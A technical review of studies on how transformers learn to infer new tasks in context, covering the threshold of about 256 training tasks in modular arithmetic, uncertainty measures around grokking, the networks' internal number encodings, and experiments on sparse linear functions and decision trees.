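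When trained on fewer than 256 tasks, these networks could solve new input pairs from those tasks if enough pairs appeared in training, but they failed on held-out tasks. With 256 or more training tasks, they could solve held-out tasks as well. Networks trained on more tasks also needed fewer examples in the input before they answered correctly.

Accuracy on the training tasks fell as accuracy on held-out tasks rose. He and colleagues interpret this as the network switching from retrieval to inference once it has too many tasks to store. But this switch doesn't fully explain the loss of accuracy. Two independent examples determine the coefficients exactly, so a perfect general method would do almost as well as retrieval after a few examples. The networks must therefore have learned an imperfect method or carried it out imperfectly. Having fewer sequences per task may also have reduced accuracy.

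He and colleagues mapped these results with early stopping, taking each network from the point in training where it performed best, and used the best of three runs. 256 is therefore the number of training tasks at which a six-layer network can learn to solve new ones, but it may no longer solve them when training ends.

When the network was trained on 256 tasks, its accuracy on held-out tasks rose during training and then fell again. With 512, the network kept its ability to solve new tasks. He and colleagues attribute the decline to competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one, the same kind of explanation that Park and colleagues and Gibson and colleagues gave for Markov chains.

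The effect of adding examples to the input supports this explanation. In networks trained on few tasks, the error on held-out tasks rose as the input got longer, which retrieval can also cause with new Markov chains. In networks trained on many tasks, the error fell steadily. With an intermediate number of tasks, it rose after the first example and then fell, much as it did in one of Park and colleagues' networks trained on 16 chains. This is evidence that a network can use both methods, but it comes only from the network's outputs. Unlike Gibson and colleagues, He and colleagues did not slow down or speed up one circuit to see whether the other took over.

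### Depth and larger primes

With 256 training tasks, the outcome depended on the number of layers. By the end of training, a two-layer network failed on held-out tasks, a four-layer network still solved many of them, and a six-layer network had mostly gone back to memorizing. With 512 tasks, networks of all three depths improved on held-out tasks from the first example onwards.

Networks needed at least two layers to solve new tasks. Two-layer networks became much less accurate on the training tasks as they gained this ability, which He et al. attribute to the more limited method these networks learned.

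In Park and colleagues' experiments with equal computation, smaller networks needed fewer Markov chains to switch to the general rule. The effect of depth is less simple because a network needs enough layers to carry out the general method, but extra layers also help it memorize. This may be why the four-layer network did best at 256 tasks. Later in training, the four-layer networks also lost the ability to solve new tasks in some conditions, but this didn't happen when He and colleagues used more tasks or more input pairs.

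They also claim that two-layer networks skip the second regime and go straight from memorizing answers to solving held-out tasks. This is hard to reconcile with their appendix, where they write that the four-regime account also holds for the other depths, so the skipped regime is one of their less certain results.

He and colleagues then replaced 29 with the larger primes 37 and 47, which give 1,369 and 2,209 possible tasks. Six-layer networks needed more training tasks before they solved new ones. At 29, the 256 training tasks make up 30% of the possible tasks, and the same share would be about 417 tasks for 37 and 672 for 47. The increase is consistent with the idea that this share matters, but doesn't establish it, because a larger prime also means more numbers to represent, more possible answers and more input pairs. Any of these could make the general method harder to learn.

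### How He and colleagues chose the tasks and built the batches

In the regression and Markov chain experiments, researchers drew the training tasks at random and then picked one of them at random for each sequence. He and colleagues did neither in their main experiments.

The training tasks were chosen in rectangles of four. A rectangle contains every combination of two values of $a$ and two values of $b$, for example (3, 5), (3, 12), (8, 5) and (8, 12). Each task shares the coefficient $a$ with one other task in the rectangle and $b$ with another. This was meant to let the network learn a new task by building on those it had already partly learned.

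They also balanced every batch (the sequences used for one weight update) so that each training task appeared equally often. With 256 tasks and 1,024 sequences per batch, each task gets four sequences. Random drawing would also give each task four on average, but a typical batch would omit about five of the 256 tasks. With 512 tasks, it would omit about 69.

Finally, they aligned the inputs across tasks. Every task in a batch received the same $x$ and $y$ values in the same order, and only the answers differed. At 256 tasks, a batch therefore contained four different input sequences, each repeated 256 times with the answers for a different task. In a small version with two tasks, it might contain these sequences:

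| Task coefficients | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | 2, 1, **11** | 1, 4, **23** |
| (8, 5) | 2, 1, **21** | 1, 4, **28** |

Since the inputs are identical, any difference between the two answers must come from the task. He et al. believe this gives the network a clearer learning signal and prevents confusion when the same input pair appears at different positions in a batch.

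To test how much the rectangles help, they trained six-layer networks on randomly chosen tasks instead, while keeping the special batches, and reported no failure to train. But the comparison can't measure the effect exactly, because they used a lower learning rate than in the main runs and took the best of two runs instead of three.

The batch design mattered far more. Without it, they write, "we could not make the model train", and networks trained on independently drawn sequences could not learn any tasks. Balance and alignment were removed together, so it is unclear which of the two the networks needed.

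They report that the loss typically stalled at around 3.0 when they trained without either the rectangles or the batch design. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. Uniform guessing gives every answer a probability of 1/29, for a loss of $\ln 29 \approx 3.37$. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-3.0} \approx 0.05$, compared with 0.034 for guessing. A network that gave the correct answer a probability of 1 on one problem in nine and guessed on the rest would have about the same loss.

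Even with all these aids, learning began unevenly. In a four-layer network trained on 256 tasks, six tasks improved almost at once while the others lagged well behind. He and colleagues say they balanced the batches because networks tend to settle on solving a handful of tasks and memorizing the training data.

### What the number 256 depends on

The failed runs show that a network may receive enough different tasks to make a general method worthwhile and still never learn it, because training stalls first. The figure of 256 therefore applies only when training works well enough for the network to learn the tasks, either by memorizing them or by finding a general rule. Unlike most training data, the data in such experiments is sorted by task, with every task equally common and the same inputs repeated for each.

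The batch design also ties other quantities to the task count. Both the number of training sequences per task and the number of different input sequences in each batch fall as the task count rises:

| Training tasks | Sequences per task over the full run | Different input sequences per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3.2 million | 16 |
| 256 | 800,000 | 4 |
| 512 | 400,000 | 2 |

Any of these changes could affect which method the network learns. Researchers could help separate the effects by varying the number of sequences per step while keeping the task count fixed, as Raventós and colleagues did. However, larger batches would also contain more distinct inputs unless researchers repeated the existing ones.

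The task count still matters. Among networks trained with the same batch design, those with more tasks clearly did better on new ones, even though they had fewer sequences for each task. This is strong evidence that more tasks favour a general method, but there is little support for 256 in particular, because the number needed changes with the network's depth and the prime.

In a related family of problems, the number of training values needed also appears to grow with the size of the problem. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) trained transformers on linear congruential generators, which produce each number from the last by the rule

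$$x_{n+1} = a x_n + c \bmod m.$$

In the harder version of the experiment, the networks had to continue sequences with a modulus $m$ that never appeared in training. They did well when training included at least about $m/4$ different moduli, which would be about 512 for $m = 2{,}048$.

This rule doesn't apply directly to the 256 tasks, because He and colleagues kept the modulus fixed and held out combinations of coefficients. The pseudo-random experiment also kept the total number of training sequences fixed, so adding moduli left fewer values of $a$ and $c$ for each modulus. Still, the rule is another reason to expect the threshold to depend on the size of the family.

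### Whether the network's uncertainty signals the change

Accuracy on held-out tasks can show when a network shifts from memorizing to a general rule, but measuring it requires the correct answers. Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, asked whether the network's own uncertainty could reveal the shift without those answers. They studied grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to do well on new data long after it has fitted its training data.

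They kept the prime 29, the six-layer network, the rectangles and the aligned inputs. They trained on 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 tasks with 30% to 80% of the input pairs, and ran each combination with four random seeds. They tested on 256 held-out tasks. Most runs lasted 100,000 steps, half as long as He and colleagues' runs, but the runs with 512 tasks lasted 200,000.

Their method treats the network's weights as uncertain. Instead of using a single set of weights, it draws several plausible sets and compares their predictions. If the sampled networks disagree with each other, Qchohi and Rossi call the uncertainty *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge about the right weights. If each network is unsure by itself, they call it *aleatoric*, a term that usually refers to noise in the data. For $S$ sampled networks with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_S$, the epistemic part is

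$$H\Big(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p_s\Big) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H(p_s), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_z p(z) \ln p(z).$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when a prediction puts all its probability on one answer and largest when all answers are equally likely. If one network gives 4 a probability of 1 and another gives 11 a probability of 1, each prediction has an entropy of zero. Their average gives each answer a probability of one half and has an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic. If both networks instead give 4 and 11 a probability of one half each, their predictions are identical and all of the uncertainty is aleatoric.

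Qchohi and Rossi obtained the plausible weights in two ways. One was IVON, a training algorithm that learns a range for every weight. The other was a last-layer Laplace approximation, which estimates, after ordinary training, how far a network's final layer could change without fitting the training data much worse.

With both methods and every share of input pairs tested, accuracy on held-out tasks was high at 256 and 512 training tasks, as long as the input pairs had appeared in training. The threshold of 256 thus reappeared in a separate study with shorter training and half the weight decay, a setting that continually shrinks the weights. But this study used the same prime, network size, rectangles and aligned inputs, so it doesn't show whether the threshold depends on them.

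Held-out tasks with *new* input pairs were harder. Networks with ordinary training solved them over a fairly wide range of conditions, but those trained with IVON did well only when most input pairs were available. The boundary of the fourth regime therefore depends on both the training algorithm and the number of tasks.

Epistemic uncertainty followed a similar pattern. It made up most of the total uncertainty when there were few tasks and dropped sharply at 256 and 512 tasks, while aleatoric uncertainty stayed high. Both estimation methods showed the drop, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of either one. The high aleatoric uncertainty means that individual networks still spread their predictions over several answers. It can't come from noise in the task, because the rule has none.

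Epistemic uncertainty can be low even when the networks haven't learned a general method. If every sampled network guessed, giving each answer a probability of 1/29, the epistemic uncertainty would be zero. It would also be low if the networks agreed on a wrong answer. The measure can be computed without the answer to the final question, but the examples in the input still need correct answers.

Qchohi and Rossi also changed the input to networks trained on 256 tasks with 80% of the input pairs. They first varied the number of examples in the input from 1 to 32. With more examples, accuracy rose steadily and aleatoric uncertainty fell, but epistemic uncertainty rose before falling. They then replaced some of the answers in the input with random numbers. Both kinds of uncertainty increased, although the weights hadn't changed and the researchers had expected noisy answers to affect the two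 kinds differently. High uncertainty can therefore result from a short or faulty input as well as from a network that hasn't learned a general method.

It is less clear whether uncertainty gives an *early* warning. In a training run of the full transformer, epistemic uncertainty peaked before accuracy reached its threshold. Qchohi and Rossi support this with a simplified model, in which they replace the transformer with linear regression and count a prediction as correct if its error is small enough. If $q$ is the probability of a correct prediction, the epistemic uncertainty in this model is

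$$-q \ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q).$$

This is largest at $q = 1/2$. But in their approximation $q$ is also the model's accuracy, and any accuracy that climbs from a low value to 95% has to pass 50% first. The early peak therefore follows from the definition and adds little support to the transformer result.

The simplified model does explain why success on new data can come later than success on training data. Late in training, the remaining errors lie mainly in directions where the training inputs vary little. These errors barely affect predictions on the training data, but they count fully on new data. If $\lambda$ is the number of unknown weights divided by the number of data points, the remaining error on new data is larger by a factor of about

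$$\frac{1}{(1-\sqrt{\lambda})^2}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.25$ the factor is 4, and with $\lambda = 0.81$ it is 100. Both errors shrink at the same exponential rate, so the error on new data, which is larger, takes longer to reach any given level. The model predicts the same delay for accuracy and for the peak in uncertainty. But it covers only one task, and its inputs contain no examples, so it can't explain why the transformer changes at 256 tasks.

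## How the modular arithmetic networks solve tasks they never saw

A network has stored nothing about a held-out task, so it must answer each query from the examples in the input. He and colleagues identified two procedures for this. *Ratio matching* multiplies one earlier example by a constant to reach the query. *Modular regression* adds several rescaled examples, so it can answer far more queries. Their two-layer network relied on ratio matching, while the four-layer network appeared to move from ratio matching to modular regression as the input got longer. They have good evidence for how the networks encode numbers and compare ratios, but they couldn't find how the four-layer network adds.

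### Ratio matching and modular regression

In the held-out task with $a = b = 6$, the rule is $z = 6x + 6y \bmod 29$. The input contains the example (3, 5), whose answer is 19, and the query (6, 10). The query is twice the example, so its answer must be twice 19, or 38, which is 9 modulo 29. Applying the rule directly gives the same answer, since $36 + 60 = 96$, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 29.

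Ratio matching works because multiplying both inputs by a number $c$ also multiplies the answer by $c$:

$$a(cx) + b(cy) = c(ax + by).$$

The query can be a multiple of the example without looking like one. Modulo 29, the pair (1, 21) is 10 times (3, 5), because 30 wraps around to 1 and 50 to 21. Comparing the ratios $y/x$, with division modulo 29, shows whether one pair is a multiple of the other. Both pairs here have the ratio 21.

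Now suppose the input also contains (1, 2), which gives 18, and the query is (4, 7). Its ratio is 9, while the examples have the ratios 21 and 2, so ratio matching can't answer it. But (4, 7) is the sum of the two example inputs, so its answer is the sum of their answers, $19 + 18 = 37$, which is 8 modulo 29. The rule gives $24 + 42 = 66$, which is also 8 modulo 29.

Modular regression generalizes this step. It looks for numbers $c_i$ that combine the examples into the query and then combines the answers in the same way:

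$$\sum_i c_i\,(x_i, y_i) = (x, y), \qquad z = \sum_i c_i z_i.$$

With two examples, the solution modulo 29 is

$$c_1 = \frac{x y_2 - x_2 y}{x_1 y_2 - x_2 y_1}, \qquad c_2 = \frac{x_1 y - x y_1}{x_1 y_2 - x_2 y_1}.$$

For the query (4, 7), both come out as 1.

Neither procedure has to work out $a$ and $b$. The post *paper club he et al on modular arithmetic part i* emphasizes this. It describes the general solution as a set of heuristics that improve with more examples, rather than as inferring the hidden coefficients and then applying them. Its author admits to inferring this from the paper, which doesn't state it outright. The description fits ratio matching well. For modular regression, the network's answers can't show whether it is right, because solving for $a$ and $b$ first would give the same answers.

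### How many queries each procedure can answer

The difference in reach is easy to calculate, although He and colleagues don't report these figures. An example other than (0, 0) has 29 multiples, including (0, 0) itself, so one example lets ratio matching answer 29 of the 841 queries. The other 840 pairs fall into 30 groups of 28 with the same ratio, if the pairs with $x = 0$ count as one group. A random non-zero example therefore matches a given non-zero query with probability 1/30, and ten random examples cover on average

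$$1 - \left(\tfrac{29}{30}\right)^{10} \approx 0.29$$

of the queries. Modular regression can answer every query once the input holds two independent examples, and two random non-zero examples are independent 29 times out of 30.

| Random examples in the input | Queries ratio matching can answer | Queries modular regression can answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 7% | 97% |
| 10 | 29% | Practically all |
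| 31 | 65% | Practically all |

The last row shows the most examples the networks could use, 31, because the last of the 32 is the query. With that many, a network that used only ratio matching and guessed the other answers would get about 66% right, below the 75% that He and colleagues required for success when they mapped their regimes.

### What the networks' answers show

To find out which procedure a network used, He and colleagues gave it examples from the task (6, 6) and then asked for the answers to all 841 queries. They compared the queries it got right with those that ratio matching could answer. (Their caption labels the predicted pattern as modular regression, but the comparison makes sense only if it shows ratio matching.)

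With one example, both the two-layer and four-layer networks could answer only queries that were multiples of it. This doesn't show which procedure they used, because modular regression and ratio matching are the same when there is only one example. With about ten examples, the four-layer network answered nearly all queries. Ratio matching would usually leave most of them unanswered, so the network must have combined information from several examples. The two-layer network still relied largely on ratio matching and did much worse.

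He and colleagues attribute this difference to depth, but the two networks were also trained differently. Both trained on 512 tasks, the two-layer network with 60% of the input pairs and the four-layer network with 80% and batches 1.5 times as large. Depth probably matters, since two-layer networks were less accurate in other runs too, but those runs don't show which procedure each network used.

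This analysis does not cover the six-layer networks in which He et al. measured the threshold of 256 tasks. They found deeper networks much harder to interpret, so their account of the two procedures may not apply to the six-layer ones.

### Encoding numbers so that multiplying becomes adding

Ratio matching requires a network to encode numbers in a useful form and to multiply and divide them. Modular regression also requires the network to add. He et al. call encoding, multiplication and addition the three *skills*, and they looked for each one inside the networks.

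*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes a procedure that some networks learn for modular addition. They represent each number as an angle on a circle and add two numbers by adding their angles, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 plus 3 gives 1.

The same trick works for multiplication if the numbers go around the circle in a different order. Modulo 29, the powers of 27 run through all the numbers from 1 to 28 before they repeat. The *discrete logarithm* of a number is the power of 27 that produces it. Multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms, and the sum wraps around at 28. For example, the logarithms of 2 and 3 are 15 and 19. Their sum, 34, wraps around to 6, which is the logarithm of $2 \times 3 = 6$.

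With this encoding, ratio matching needs only addition and subtraction of logarithms. For the example (3, 5) and the query (6, 10):

| Quantity | Calculation with logarithms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the example, 5/3 | 22 − 19 | 3 |
| Ratio of the query, 10/6 | 9 − 6 | 3 |
| Factor, 6/3 | 6 − 19 = −13 | 15, the logarithm of 2 |
| Answer, 2 × 19 | 15 + 23 = 38 | 10, the logarithm of 9 |

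He et al. found this order in the networks. In the two-layer network, one first-layer head attended only to the current token and the two before it, roughly the span of one three-token example. They fixed the earlier examples, varied the last pair over all 841 possibilities and plotted the head's outputs along the two directions of greatest variation. The points formed small circles arranged in a large circle. Both kinds of circle followed the order of the logarithms, and zero, which has no logarithm, lay in the middle. The pattern did not change with the task or the position in the input.

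A head in the second layer also attended to earlier examples. Its outputs formed circles too, but their arrangement changed with the task and the position, so this head carries some information about the task. In networks that had trained on too few tasks to solve new ones, the attention patterns became patchy and the circles lost their shape.

The two plotted directions account for only about 40% of the variation in the first head's output and about 20% in the second's. The four-layer network has a head with a similar circle of circles, although its input vectors for the individual numbers have no such structure.

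### Newer evidence on the encoding

Two workshop papers from 2026 make the logarithmic encoding more credible by finding related encodings in networks trained only on multiplication. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained a one-layer transformer to multiply the numbers from 1 to 112 modulo 113. Earlier researchers had described the encoding as a combination of waves of every frequency, with no simple pattern. When Nguyen ordered the numbers by their logarithms, four frequencies dominated, and 496 of the 512 feed-forward neurons responded almost entirely to a single frequency, compared with none in ordinary number order.

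These waves suggest how a network can read off a product. In Nguyen's account, the score for a candidate answer $c$ is approximately

$$\sum_k A_k \cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k}{112}\big(\log a + \log b - \log c\big)\Big),$$

where $k$ runs over the four frequencies and $A_k$ is the strength of each wave. For the correct answer the bracket is zero or a multiple of 112, so every cosine equals 1. For wrong answers, the cosines partly cancel.

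One of the four frequencies is 56, half of 112, so a wave of that frequency takes one value for even logarithms and the opposite value for odd ones. The same split had already appeared in the two-layer networks that He and colleagues studied, where the input vectors form one circle for numbers with even logarithms and another for numbers with odd ones. The team could not explain it. The split is useful for multiplication because a product has an even logarithm exactly when the logarithms of its two factors are both even or both odd. That may be why both studies found it.

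Nguyen reports the logarithmic encoding for ten primes, and in about 80% of random seeds at 113. The experiment left out zero. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) included it and studied moduli that are not prime, mainly $165 = 3 \times 5 \times 11$. With such a modulus, multiplying by some numbers loses information that no further multiplication can recover. The network grouped numbers by the largest factor they share with 165, and each of the larger groups had its own wave encoding. A prime modulus gives only two groups, zero and everything else, which fits the zero at the centre of He and colleagues' circles. Predictions from this account explained 71% to 99% of the variation in the network's output scores, depending on the group. Chen and colleagues stress that their evidence is only correlational.

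Transformers also learn encodings other than circles for modular arithmetic. In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, networks trained on a modulus of 2,048, a power of two, learned to encode the binary digits. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, found no circles when they gave every symbol a new meaning in each sequence. Their networks relied on symbolic shortcuts, such as looking for an earlier copy of the same problem or recognising the element that leaves others unchanged. A fixed circular encoding helps a network only if each symbol always stands for the same number, as it does in He and colleagues' experiments.

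### Comparing ratios inside the network

To look for multiplication and division, He and colleagues compared the vectors inside the network for different queries, again with the earlier examples fixed. In the first layer of the two-layer network and the third layer of the four-layer network, queries with the same ratio $y/x$ had similar vectors. Later layers would therefore receive similar vectors for the pairs above, (3, 5), (6, 10) and (1, 21). The activations of neurons in the feed-forward layers also varied in regular patterns with $x$ and $y$. He and colleagues concluded that the feed-forward layers carry out the division.

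This closely fits ratio matching. The answers alone don't imply that the network represents ratios, so finding ratios in its vectors is separate evidence for the procedure. The second layer of the two-layer network then picked out the ratios that occurred in the examples, much like a statistical induction head that matches ratios instead of symbols.

The vectors in the last layer of the four-layer network changed as the input grew. With two examples, they were nearly identical for all queries except those whose ratio matched one of the examples. Modular regression can answer every query from two independent examples, so the network was not yet using them fully. This pattern is the best evidence that the network begins with ratio matching.

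With more examples, queries with the same answer had similar vectors in the last layer. He et al. take this as a sign of modular regression. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because the network's output comes directly from the last layer, so any network that gets the answers right should group queries by answer there.

### Why the procedure depends on depth and on the number of examples

He and colleagues attribute the two-layer network's failure to combine examples to its limited capacity, which could mean too few weights or too few successive steps. The formula for $c_1$ makes a shortage of steps plausible. Ratio matching needs only the ratio from each example, which the network can compute before it compares any examples. The factor $c_1$ depends on the query and two examples together. Computing it takes four products, two subtractions and a division, and the network must then rescale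 the answers and add them. Widening the two-layer network would help to separate the two explanations, but He and colleagues kept the width at 512 throughout.

The four-layer network also tolerated wrong answers in its input. In longer inputs, changing one answer had no effect, wherever the change occurred. The network still performed well when about 40% of the answers were wrong. The two-layer network was much more sensitive to wrong answers.

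Modular regression from two examples would be less robust, because a wrong answer in either example would usually spoil the result. He et al. suggest that the four-layer network uses something like a weighted average over many examples. This could work even if 40% of the answers were wrong. Both answers in a random pair of examples would then be right 36% of the time. The remaining pairs would mostly give wrong results, but these would be spread over many possible answers, at roughly 2% each, so the correct answer would easily win a vote among pairs.

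Averaging could also explain why the four-layer network needs more than two examples. Two examples form only one pair, while ten form 45. If the network combines examples roughly, it might need many pairs before the right answer stands out. What He and colleagues call an algorithmic shift could then be a single procedure that gradually improves, and the experiments don't rule this out. Ratio matches would stand out first because they are easiest to compute.

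According to He and colleagues, the two-layer network lacked the four-layer network's resilience even to a single wrong answer. Pure ratio matching doesn't easily explain this, because one wrong answer among 31 examples should then affect only about one query in 30. The two-layer network probably carries out ratio matching imperfectly, or mixes it with something else.

### Is this skill composition?

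He and colleagues describe their results as *skill composition*, in which a network combines abilities it already has to solve a new problem. The four-layer network's answers show that it combines examples. There is also evidence inside the network for two of the three skills, since the circles show an encoding suited to multiplication and the similarity patterns show that the network represents ratios.

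The evidence for addition comes almost entirely from the networks' answers. He and colleagues found no clear signals of it like those earlier researchers saw in networks trained on addition alone. In one such network, described in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), a simple wave formula accounted for 98% to 99% of the variation in every head's attention. In the four-layer network, the logarithmic encoding helps addition less than any other skill. The answers 19 and 18 have the logarithms 23 and 25, but their sum, 8, has the logarithm 17, which the network can't get by simply adding or subtracting the other two. It might convert the numbers back to their ordinary order before adding them, or it might store the results in some kind of table.

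He and colleagues also claim that the network develops its general solution by combining the training *tasks* it has already solved. Neither procedure supports this, because both combine only examples of the current task. The researchers chose training tasks in rectangles because of this idea, but six-layer networks also trained on randomly chosen tasks.

The internal evidence is correlational too. He and colleagues did not switch off the circular heads or replace their outputs to see whether the answers changed, and they only suspect that the other heads are unimportant. Todd and colleagues did test their symbolic shortcuts this way. They took one attention head's output from a sequence where copying worked and inserted it into a sequence where copying was impossible. This raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, while doing the same with any other head raised it by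 no more than 0.08.

*Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) provides stronger evidence of composition in a simpler task. Exoo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 59, where the input gave the numbers either directly or through variables, as in "c = 1, b = 17, c + b". The network got more than 99% right on pairs of numbers left out of training in every form. Its last feed-forward layer received almost the same vector whether the numbers came directly or through variables. The researchers then ran only the part of the network that adds, without the attention step that finds the numbers, and it got 99.94% of all sums right. These results show that the network has an addition module that it reuses for both kinds of input.

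Their network had an advantage because its training data included sums without variables, which it learned first. The networks in He et al. were never trained on one skill separately, so they may not contain an addition module that works by itself. A comparable test would insert two rescaled answers into the later layers of the four-layer network and check whether it outputs their sum.

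## Sparse linear functions, decision trees and other function classes

Researchers have also asked how many kinds of rule beyond Markov chains and modular arithmetic a transformer can learn to infer from examples. Much of that work follows *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), in which Garg, Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on sparse linear functions, decision trees and small neural networks. Their networks learned to infer new functions of all three kinds. However, the training data hardly ever repeated a function, so these results can't show how many functions a network needs. Three later studies did limit the pool of tasks, but they used other non-linear problems, and two of them found a gradual change from memorizing to general rules.

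### Learning a class from fresh functions

A *function class* is a set of functions of the same form, such as all linear functions of 20 numbers. For each training prompt, Garg and colleagues drew a new function from the class, picked random inputs of 20 Gaussian numbers each, and listed them with their outputs. They trained a separate 12-layer transformer on each class for 500,000 steps with 64 prompts per step, or 32 million prompts per transformer.

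In a 3-sparse linear function, $f(x) = w \cdot x$, only three of the 20 weights in $w$ differ from zero. A decision tree of depth 4 checks the sign of one input number at a time. After four checks it reaches one of 16 leaves, and the value stored there is the output. The third class consisted of two-layer networks with 100 hidden units,

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{100} \alpha_i \max(0,\, w_i \cdot x).$$

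The table compares the transformers with standard methods that received the same examples. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.

| Function class | Examples in the input | Transformer's error | Error of other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-sparse linear functions | 5 | 0.58 | Lasso 0.62 |
| 3-sparse linear functions | 10 | 0.09 | Lasso 0.08 |
| Decision trees of depth 4 | 100 | 0.12 | Greedy tree learning 0.80, boosting 0.62 |
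| Two-layer networks | 100 | 0.17 | Network trained on the examples 0.17 |

Lasso is least squares with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Greedy learning builds one decision tree by choosing the most useful test at each step, and boosting adds up the predictions of many small trees.

The decision-tree result looks the most impressive, but the comparison is uneven. The transformer had trained on millions of trees from exactly this distribution, while the standard methods had only the 100 examples and a few tuned settings. The trees also depend only on the signs of the inputs, and when Garg and colleagues gave the standard methods the signs directly, those methods' errors fell to 0.50 and 0.31, still well above the transformer's. The transformer had learned a method that suits these trees but may not suit trees of another kind.

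Lasso is a good practical method for sparse functions, but not the best possible one. There are only 1,140 ways to choose three inputs out of 20. Without noise, any three inputs can fit three examples exactly, but a fourth example almost certainly rules out every wrong choice. A method that checked all 1,140 choices would make no errors from four examples onwards. The transformer's error with five examples was 0.58, although each choice had appeared about 28,000 times in training on average. It had learned to exploit sparsity about as well as Lasso does, but not to check every choice.

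The transformer trained on two-layer networks could also solve linear functions, which it had not trained on. Its error was 0.05 after 50 examples and 0.01 after 100. Least squares fits linear functions exactly with only 20 examples. A two-layer network fitted to the same examples improved at a similar rate to the transformer, with errors of 0.04 and 0.003 at the same points. This suggests the transformer did something like fitting a small network, but similar error curves are weak evidence for a shared method.

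### What Garg and colleagues tested with a limited pool

Like Edelman and colleagues' work with fresh Markov chains, these experiments can't be used to locate a transition from memorizing to a general rule. But Garg and colleagues also ran two tests with limited data, both on ordinary linear functions. In one, they fixed a set of weight vectors before training and drew fresh inputs for every prompt. A network trained on 1,000 vectors had some success with new functions, and one trained on 10,000 did almost as well as the unrestricted network. In the other, they fixed the complete prompts, including the inputs. A network trained on 100,000 prompts had some success, and one trained on a million came close to the unrestricted network.

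They also calculated the error a network would make if it picked the nearest weight vector from training. The best of 10,000 vectors would leave an error of about 0.5 on a new function, and the best of 32 million would leave about 0.2. The unrestricted network's error was below 0.001 after 40 examples, so it can't have been just picking a vector from training.

Garg and colleagues did not measure a threshold in the number of training tasks for sparse linear functions or decision trees, and the later studies with limited pools of training tasks used other function classes. This work therefore does not show how many training functions a network needs to learn a general rule for these two classes, or whether the shift from memorizing would be sharp.

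To measure such a threshold, researchers would first have to decide whether to count complete functions or only choices of inputs. A sparse function has a discrete part, the choice of three inputs, and a continuous part, their weights. A network can store both parts if the pool consists of complete functions, but it must estimate new weights for every prompt if the pool limits only the choices of inputs. There are also only 1,140 possible choices, so a large pool of them would leave few held-out tasks.

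Decision trees have the same two parts, but far more possible structures. A tree of depth 4 has 15 nodes that each check one of 20 inputs, which gives $20^{15}$ (about $3 \times 10^{19}$) possible assignments. Many of these describe the same function, but 32 million prompts could still cover only a tiny fraction of them. So the network trained on trees can't have stored every structure, whereas training on sparse linear functions did cover every choice of inputs.

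### Pools of monomial sets

The closest experiment to a task-count test for sparse functions comes from Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*. Their inputs were lists of ten numbers. A *degree-2 monomial* is the product of two of these numbers or the square of one, such as $x_1x_4$ or $x_3^2$, and there are 55 in total. Each function used a set $S$ of ten monomials:

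$$f(x) = \sum_{(i,j) \in S} w_{ij}\, x_i x_j.$$

If we treat the 55 monomials as the inputs, this is a sparse linear function with ten non-zero weights.

Before training, Panwar and colleagues chose $K$ sets of ten monomials. For each prompt, they picked one of these sets and drew new weights for its monomials. They trained networks with $K$ equal to 10, 20, 40, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000, and tested them on the training sets and new ones. $K$ therefore counts sets rather than complete functions, and a held-out task is a new set. A network that has stored all $K$ sets must still estimate the ten weights from the prompt.

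The best prediction for the training pool has the same form as the retrieval formula in linear regression:

$$\hat{f}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_k\, \hat{f}_k(x).$$

Here $\hat{f}_k$ is the least-squares prediction using only the monomials in set $k$, and $\beta_k$ is the probability, given the examples, that set $k$ produced them. Panwar and colleagues tested a formula of this kind on a simpler mixture of two groups of linear functions whose average weights differed. The transformer's predictions matched the formula almost exactly, in both their errors and their implied weights. Recognizing the group and estimating the function therefore need not be separate steps.

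The monomial experiments compared the networks with three general methods: least squares and Lasso, each on all 55 monomials, and another transformer trained on the full range of sets. Least squares needs 55 examples to determine all the weights. Lasso needs fewer because it can use the fact that most of them are zero.

Retrieval has an advantage here mainly because it takes less computation. A wrong set of ten monomials can fit ten examples exactly, but it will almost certainly fail to fit an eleventh. Eleven examples would therefore identify the right set in a stored pool and, in principle, among all of the roughly 29 billion possible sets. Ten stored sets are easy to check one by one, but a network that has to handle every possible set needs a shortcut such as Lasso, which uses more examples to avoid the search. This could explain why more general networks are somewhat less accurate on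 the training tasks.

With small pools, the networks did poorly on new sets. As $K$ grew, their error on new sets approached that of least squares and then that of Lasso. Their error on the training sets rose at the same time, until the two errors were almost identical. Panwar and colleagues describe a steady shift and don't report a threshold. Each pool size they tested was two to five times the previous one, so the experiment could have missed an abrupt change between two sizes, but the evidence suggests a gradual one. They found similar results with functions built from sine and cosine waves.

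Success on new sets is good evidence for a general method, because even the largest pool held only a tiny fraction of the possible sets. Choosing ten monomials from 55 gives about $3 \times 10^{10}$ sets, so the largest pool, with 5,000, held about one in six million. The paper's figure of roughly $3^{10}$, or 59,049, possible sets is too low and would make that pool more than 8% of the total. The stored set closest to a new one would typically share only six of its ten monomials, so a network that relied on it would leave out four of the terms it needed.

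Every run used 32 million prompts, so each set appeared about 3.2 million times with $K = 10$ but only 6,400 times with $K = 5{,}000$. This difference in repetition may have contributed to the shift.

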